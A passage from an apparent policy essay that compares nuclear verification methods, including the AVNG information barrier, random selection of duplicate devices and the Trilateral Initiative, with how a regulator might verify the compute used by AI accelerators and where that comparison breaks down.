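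AVNG has an open mode, which displays the full data for an unclassified test item, and a secure mode, which shows only the lights. Inspectors could not rely on a test in open mode if the system behaved differently in secure mode, so the builders used two computers. One controls the mode and has sensors that distinguish classified from unclassified containers. The other performs the measurements and can send data to the first but receive nothing from it. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues) explains that the measuring computer performs the same operations for every item because it has no information about whether the item is classified.

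### Choosing at random among duplicates

Inspectors could check a measuring system more thoroughly in their own laboratory, but the host won't let them take away a device that has measured a classified object. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, describe a way around this:

1. The host presents several supposedly identical copies.
2. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement.
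3. They pick one or more others at random and take them home.
4. They take those copies apart. If the copies are sound and truly identical to the one in use, that one should be sound too.

Suppose the host presents ten copies and has rigged *m* of them. The inspectors use one and dismantle three others. The host succeeds only if the copy in use is rigged and the other three are sound:

*P = (m/10) × C(10 − m, 3) / C(9, 3)*

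Here *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The host does best by rigging two copies, which gives it a 13% chance of success but also a 53% chance that the inspectors get at least one rigged copy to dismantle.

This calculation assumes that the inspectors would recognize a rigged copy and that nobody changes the chosen device afterward. MacArthur and colleagues consider the second assumption especially hard to guarantee for a large machine inside the host's facility, far from the border. They recommend building systems from small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry home, although modules that are too small are hard to track. They also stress that random selection gives the inspectors more time and access to examine the equipment but doesn't authenticate it by itself.

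### A demonstration without an agreement

VNIIEF demonstrated AVNG over three days in June 2009 in Sarov, Russia. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the system produced the correct lights every time. A 3.5-kilogram plutonium source with a ratio of 0.07 got three green lights. A 1-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.25 was expected to pass only the first test. The operators also opened a door during a secure measurement and cut the power during another run, and the system shut down as designed.

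The US observers saw this only on video, which they watched each afternoon in a conference room outside the secure area. To check that a video was new, they gave their hosts an unpredictable object to serve as a nonce, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, and chose which source to measure next.

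These checks made it hard to show the observers an old recording. They did much less to rule out a rigged machine, since Russian institutes had built the system, made the plutonium sources and measured them beforehand. The US had helped specify the design and reviewed the measurement data. Every plutonium source was unclassified, although the operators disguised one container as classified to test the secure mode. The demonstration showed that the design could work between cooperating laboratories but didn't test it against a host that wanted to cheat.

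The Trilateral Initiative also never settled how to authenticate equipment. One option was for the IAEA to build the equipment and let the states review it, which might have taken 18 months. The working group preferred to have the states build several copies and let the IAEA examine a sample and seal the rest. Thomas Shea, who had headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, still called the question unresolved in 2014, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* (2014). The parties also hadn't decided what would happen if a measurement revealed an anomaly.

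The initiative ended for political reasons before these gaps could stop it. The US wanted to submit whole plutonium cores from its weapons, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into 2-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA couldn't get approval from Moscow to negotiate, and new governments in both countries had other priorities. The experts had drafted a model agreement, but neither country negotiated an agreement with the IAEA to put it into practice. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think the model could still serve as a basis for future agreements.

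### Using the same methods on accelerators

The IAEA never relies on the supplier's word alone, and a regulator could adopt the same rule for Calder's chips. The regulator would supplement Calder's certificates with its own keys, seals and samples. For instance, inspectors could seal AI servers and certify the GPUs inside them.

| IAEA practice | Equivalent for accelerators | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
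| Sign data close to the sensor | The GPU signs its own measurements, with a key that the regulator has certified | Calder's design still determines what the GPU measures |
| Test instruments with a known source | Run a calculation of known size and read the GPU's operation counter | Firmware might recognize the test |
| Approve and install every patch | Require the regulator's signature on new firmware | Security fixes may have to wait |
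| Withhold readings until the operator has declared | Collect the operator's computing figures before revealing any estimate | The operator may be able to guess the estimate from its own power data |
| Stop relying on compromised equipment | Mark the affected GPUs "unverified" | One design flaw could affect every GPU of a model |

The known calculation would work only on chips with trustworthy operation counters, which don't exist yet. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 42 minutes to perform 10¹⁸ operations, and its counter should rise by 10¹⁸. But Calder, or an operator that had altered the firmware, could make the counter accurate only during recognizable tests. AVNG's builders dealt with this problem by keeping information about the item away from the measuring computer. A regulator could make its test calculation look like ordinary training and run it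 at unpredictable times, though a GPU has to receive far more information about its work than AVNG's measuring computer did.

Withholding the regulator's estimate from the operator matters most near a legal threshold. Suppose an operator has used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations for a training run, and the regulator's rough estimate from power use is 0.95 × 10²⁵. An operator that saw the estimate first could declare 0.96 × 10²⁵ and stay below the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. Having to declare first would make it risk choosing a figure inconsistent with the estimate.

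A regulator could also copy Rokkasho's unequal treatment of vessels. It might accept Calder's evidence for a university's 50 GPUs and reserve full inspections for clusters above a legal size threshold.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Rokkasho has about 120 measuring systems and cameras. A data center with 100,000 GPUs has about 12,500 servers, roughly a hundred times as many boxes to seal, and there are millions of accelerators worldwide. The IAEA's kind of laboratory review would still be manageable at that scale because a laboratory needs to review each chip model only once. Sealing would be harder because someone has to attach and inspect every seal.

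The IAEA's instruments are also simpler than GPUs. A neutron counter can do the same job for many years with little change, whereas a GPU gets frequent driver updates and is much harder to check against its design.

A GPU is also both the measuring instrument and the thing under inspection. The IAEA can lock a plant's operator out of a camera without stopping the plant, but a regulator can't lock an operator out of a GPU it needs for its work. Unlike plutonium, which can't tamper with the detector that measures it, software running on a GPU might be able to exploit a flaw in the firmware that reports on it.

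Random selection also works less well on the GPUs, because each has its own secret key and so no two are identical. Taking apart 300 of them would not show whether Calder had kept copies of the keys in the rest.

Nuclear methods fit the devices around an accelerator much better than the accelerator itself. A large data center might need only a few hundred power meters and network taps, which the regulator could own, seal and calibrate. The regulator could buy ten identical taps, install one at random and take three others apart. It could use readings from these devices to challenge an operator's claim about how much work its GPUs did, but not to identify the GPUs' firmware.

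The IAEA can also insist on access. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept IAEA safeguards, so a plant operator in one of them can't simply refuse to have a sealed camera in the building. No treaty gives an international body the same right in data centers. A national regulator would need a law letting its inspectors install equipment, and even then its authority would end at the border.
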